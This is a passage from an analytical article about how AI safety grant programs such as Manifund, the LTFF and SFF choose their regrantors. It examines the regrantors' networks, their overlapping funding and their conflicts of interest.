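Ten of the 45 people have worked at one of three organisations. Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Lisa Thiergart have all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Lawrence Chan, Joel Becker and Ted Suzman have worked at METR or its predecessor, ARC Evals. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded the research group Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn was a fellow there, and Yafah Edelman is its chief strategy officer. The true number is probably higher, because many of the published biographies are only one line long.

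At least five people had organised for the effective altruism movement. Habryka ran its main conferences in 2015 and 2016, Gleave led a careers group at Cambridge, and Weinberg ran the movement's group at Tufts University. Manifund records that Ryan Kidd ran a student group for about three years while living in Australia, and Becker had started a project called EA Bahamas. Organisers meet many people early in their careers and learn who turns up and who does the work, which helps in making small grants. They are also the people others in the movement are most likely to know.

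Two of the LTFF's three permanent managers in 2021 had worked in trading. Bergal had worked at Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and Gleave at a firm his biography doesn't name. Marcus Abramovitch ran a cryptocurrency fund when he became a Manifund regrantor. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* describes an SFF speculation grantor who spent a decade in hedge funds to donate his earnings and now runs his own AI safety fund. Habryka would like to recruit Ben Hoskin, who manages a hedge fund and used to publish long reviews of AI charities.

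A small minority of the 45, at least five people, have traded or run a fund, including Mowshowitz, a former trader, and Aschenbrenner, who now runs the investment firm Situational Awareness. Traders are used to putting numbers on uncertain bets, and effective altruists have long encouraged people to take well-paid jobs so they can donate.

The people chosen seem to be concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, though the rosters don't give addresses, so those living there can't be counted. Manifund's first group was centred on the region, and Weinberg was disappointed that it had hardly anyone from Britain, the movement's other main base. Four people on Manifund's lists have worked at Constellation in Berkeley: Weinberg, Lauren Mangla, Alexandra Bates and Noah Birnbaum.

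People keep their old contacts when they move, though, so an address can be a misleading guide to someone's network. Kidd earned his doctorate in Queensland and said in a statement Manifund published that he has personal and professional ties to Australia's AI safety community. In May 2026 he made two grants, of about $2,000 and $3,000, for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference.

### From grantee to grantmaker

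Several people received money from one of these programs before helping to give it out. Manifund names three such people among its first ten regrantors of 2025: Besiroglu, whose grant was for Epoch; Thiergart, who was then at MIRI; and Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research.

Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch gave Hobbhahn's new organisation, Apollo, $335,000 in the second half of 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Apollo then built tests for whether AI systems scheme against their users, and grew from eight people to about forty. Two years after that grant, Hobbhahn had a regranting budget himself. Manifund lists ten grants from him, worth about $83,000, and several paid for small pieces of work on testing AI models. Besiroglu and Thiergart have no recorded grants in the same period, so only Hobbhahn's grants show how one of the three former grantees has done as a regrantor.

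Ethan Perez, who leads a research team at Anthropic, took a similar route. In 2023 Aschenbrenner put $400,000 into research that Perez was mentoring, after Perez contacted him about a shortage of computing power. By 2026 Perez was also a regrantor and had given $100,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. The change from recipient to grantmaker can be quick. In May 2025 three regrantors gave $5,000 each to the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, and in June team member Larsen made his first grants of the cycle.

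In 2025 SFF recommended $371,000 for Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch, and in 2026 he served as an SFF recommender. He then published the most detailed criticism of SFF that anyone has written, so at least one former grantee felt free to criticize its funder.

Manifund itself grew out of this kind of funding. An offer from a Future Fund regrantor started the first investment round for Manifold, Chen's betting site, and Zhang gave the site an early grant from the LTFF. Manifund now lists Zhang among the people it would like to give a budget, and its staff admit that they "might be biased" in liking his grant to Manifold.

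A former grantee knows what it is like to wait four months for an answer, and the program has already seen how they work. But someone whose research the program's regrantors consider misguided will not get a grant, and so will never be considered for a regranting budget.

### Contacts as part of the job

This overlap may exist partly because grantmakers need good contacts, and people with good contacts in a small field know each other. Hubinger, for example, had mentored Jesse Hoogland before funding the group that became Timaeus. Gleave had mentored Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and was still working with him when he gave him $10,500 to write an introduction to a new branch of mathematics that safety researchers wanted to learn. Abramovitch gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, partly on Neel Nanda's recommendation. Bloom now leads a team at the British government's AI Security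 Institute.

By Manifund's own count, regrantors initiated only 16 of the 54 grants it funded in 2023. The rest presumably came through its open call, in which anyone could post a proposal. Chen spent half of his budget on projects he found there. One was Neuronpedia, a tool that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use to look inside AI models. Chen gave it its first funding, $2,500. Becker had expected his contacts to be his main strength, but he reported in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that they had hardly mattered.

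Contacts seem to help more with judging a project than with finding it. A public form would have told Gleave that Farrugia-Roberts wanted money, but Gleave needed to know him to be confident that the young researcher could explain difficult mathematics clearly. This is a stronger argument for choosing people who have supervised, taught or hired many others than for choosing people who merely have many acquaintances.

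### Choosing people one already knows

The other possibility is that the people choosing trust those they have met. A commenter on Manifund's launch thought this was unavoidable early on, because anyone who starts a project recruits through friends and colleagues. He wrote that only a blinded application process would prevent it, and that blinding would have drawbacks. EA Funds did blind its work tests, and people who had been recommended directly to it scored better than others, so its organisers' acquaintances had strengths beyond being familiar.

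The two explanations predict different rosters. A program that wanted contacts to find new projects would look for people whose contacts it lacked, and they would find different things to fund. A program that relied on trust would end up with people who know one another and hear about the same projects.

Manifund's grants between April 2025 and June 2026 fit the second description better than you would expect from its criteria. Three or more regrantors backed each of 13 projects, which together received about $984,000, roughly half of the total. Five regrantors gave to Forethought, and four gave to each of several others, including Lightcone Infrastructure and AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress with interactive demonstrations.

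Regrantors may have funded the same projects for reasons other than shared acquaintances. They can read each other's grants on a public website, and an excellent proposal should attract several of them. Some of the gifts were tiny, such as the $50 that Nuño Sempere added to Richard Ngo's $100,000 for the training group Apart Research. Still, regrantors with separate sources of projects would have been unlikely to put half their money into the same 13 projects.

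The LTFF's record suggests the same. Its private search left the same three people in its permanent seats, as one would expect if the people deciding gave a lot of weight to having seen someone do the job. Valuing that is sensible, but it means that the first appointment, which EA Funds made informally, greatly influenced who held the seats later.

### A shortage of willing experts

Perhaps few other people know enough to do this work, but enough want to that Manifund had a waiting list in its first summer. Chen was pleased with the quality of the applicants, and by the end of 2023 he had given four of them (Kidd, Renan Araujo, Becker and Sempere) budgets, out of that year's eleven smaller ones.

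People with both deep expertise and free time are much harder to find. Manifund's first year allows a rough comparison between two groups of regrantors. Its donor picked five people with outstanding credentials and gave them up to about $400,000 each. Its staff chose the other eleven, many with little or no grantmaking record, and gave them about $50,000 each. Manifund called this "hits-based delegating", meaning it expected some choices to disappoint and a few to do very well.

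| Manifund in 2023 | Donor's choices | Staff's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
| Total budget | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
| Manifund's own rating | 7 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |

The experts each had about eight times as much money as members of the other group, but both groups initiated an average of one grant per person. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants in all. Much of the experts' money looked likely to go unspent until the last weeks of December, when three of them used up what remained. They recommended so much at once that Manifund had to turn down two grants it would otherwise have approved. Its staff concluded that the experts were busy and that $400,000 was too little to make them rearrange their work.

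The comparison suggests that a program can find willing people quite easily if it stops insisting on the most admired ones. Manifund would like to have Gleave back in 2026, for example, but on his Manifund profile he asks people not to email him about grants because he is no longer active there. The comparison doesn't show whose grants were better, and Manifund was evaluating its own choices.

Supply, contacts and trust each explain only part of who is chosen. Supply limits the choice of senior technical researchers, and contacts help when a program wants someone to vouch for an unknown person. Trust explains why programs choose the same people again even when there is a waiting list.

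### People from outside the usual circles

SFF's Fairness Track is the closest available test of what happens when a program deliberately chooses people from outside the usual networks. None of its three recommenders in 2025 (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman) appears on another program's roster. But neither do four of SFF's other six named recommenders, so SFF as a whole draws on a wider group than Lightcone Commons does.

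Of the $1.8 million granted on the Fairness recommenders' advice, about $506,000 went to three projects that no other track supported: the AI & Democracy Foundation, a laboratory at Cornell University led by Angelina Wang, and a collaboration between a Berkeley charity and a cybersecurity centre. The Fairness recommenders gave nothing to MIRI or Lightcone Infrastructure, which the other tracks favoured.

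They also gave $488,000 to two well-established AI safety organizations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and FAR AI, which Gleave runs. The outsiders thus gave about as much to familiar organizations as to projects that only they had noticed. Choosing them changed which projects received money but had little effect on where the money went overall, because their advice directed only about 5% of the round's money.

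The clearest example at Manifund is Gavriel Kleinwaks, who worked on biosecurity and policy at 1Day Sooner, a health charity, and was the only regrantor in 2023 to focus on biosecurity. Biosecurity projects received $97,000 through Manifund that year, $41,700 of it from a single grant she made, so without her they might have received little more than half as much.

Some of Manifund's other unusual choices had closer ties to the people choosing them than it might seem. In 2026, its staff wrote that they had mixed well-known people with "people who were less connected", and gave Becker as an example of someone who had gone on to do well. Although he was perhaps an outsider to AI safety research, they had praised his extensive connections in effective altruism when they appointed him in 2023.

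EA Funds chose a director from outside AI safety, Loïc Watine, who had spent 16 years in development charities. But he oversees all the funds, and Lowe Lundin, who runs the AI fund, had already made AI grants elsewhere.

### How close networks affect the grants

When Manifund launched, a commenter named Gideon argued that regranting is supposed to be good at exploring but loses most of this advantage if the regrantors know the same people. He wanted more regrantors from Africa, Asia and Latin America, more women, and more people trained in the humanities and social sciences. He also suggested giving a sceptic of longtermism a budget to fund criticism of it. Another reader asked sarcastically whether Manifund should recruit Trump supporters and people without any formal education. Chen answered that he would love to find Republicans and people who had not been to college.

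When regrantors' networks overlap, together they can hear of far fewer projects. As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 projects are worth considering and each regrantor hears of 50. Ten regrantors with unrelated contacts would together hear of about 326. If all ten belonged to one circle in which only 150 of the projects ever came up, they would hear of about 147, and an eleventh member would add less than one new project on average. An outsider who heard of 50 of the remaining 350 would add 50, and could improve the program even with much worse judgment than the insiders.

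Manifund's 2023 grants matched the backgrounds of the people choosing them. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million and AI governance $112,000, although some projects count under more than one heading. The five people with large budgets all came from technical AI work or companies that build AI, and they controlled most of the money. Manifund now says it would like to broaden into policy and advocacy. The LTFF's managers in 2021 likewise had expertise mainly in AI and long-range strategy, and the fund planned to ask outside experts about everything else. By the time it closed, it was funding mostly AI work.

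The donors wanted much of this narrowness. Manifund's main donor had asked for AI safety, and one of the regrantors replied to Gideon that the group contained a reasonable variety of approaches to it. A narrow group can also broaden the field if its taste differs from the biggest funder's. Larsen and Mangla both said they gave to Lightcone Infrastructure partly because it has trouble raising money from the usual sources.

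Those two grants also show how conflicts of interest arise. Larsen and Mangla work at the AI Futures Project, which was collaborating with Lightcone on new projects, and together they gave $60,000 of the $135,000 that Lightcone received from Manifund's regrantors. Both disclosed the connection in public notes. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, hopes to recruit the head of the AI Futures Project as an evaluator. Each step is reasonable, but an applicant who knows neither organisation is at a disadvantage.

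The sums are larger at SFF, which recommended $2.9 million for MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025. Those two organisations now supply three of the seven evaluators at Lightcone Commons.

Manifund uses a form to ask regrantors to disclose any romantic, professional, financial, family or housemate relationship with a recipient, as a grant to Epoch shows. Kidd, for example, disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to one recipient's organisation and had recently accepted an invitation to speak at its conference. In another comment on Manifund, the writer disclosed that the applicant might one day move into a house the writer ran with friends. Readers can discount such recommendations, which they could not do at the Future Fund.

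Manifund replies that its donors are paying for regrantors' closeness to the people they fund. In its advice on good grants, it says it would rather see Hubinger fund the junior researchers he mentors through MATS than fund MATS itself. MATS is well known and can raise money from large foundations, but the researchers are not well known, and Hubinger may be the only person with a budget who has watched them work. A strict rule against funding one's own students would have ruled out his grant to Hoogland, which Manifund considers the best it has made.

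This argument is convincing for a first grant of $10,000 or $50,000 to somebody with no public record. It is much weaker for a large grant to an organisation with a website, staff and several years of published work, because a stranger can judge such an organisation nearly as well as a friend can. Programs could reasonably accept close ties on small early grants and ask for a second opinion from someone unconnected on large ones.

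Becker came across a British team that planned to detect infections faster and disinfect air with ultraviolet light. The team needed money within weeks to meet a government deadline. Becker had a conflict of interest, so he gave nothing and told Kleinwaks about the plan. She spoke to the team, found the case persuasive and funded the whole proposal from her own budget. This was possible because Manifund had a regrantor who understood the subject and wasn't already a friend of the applicants.
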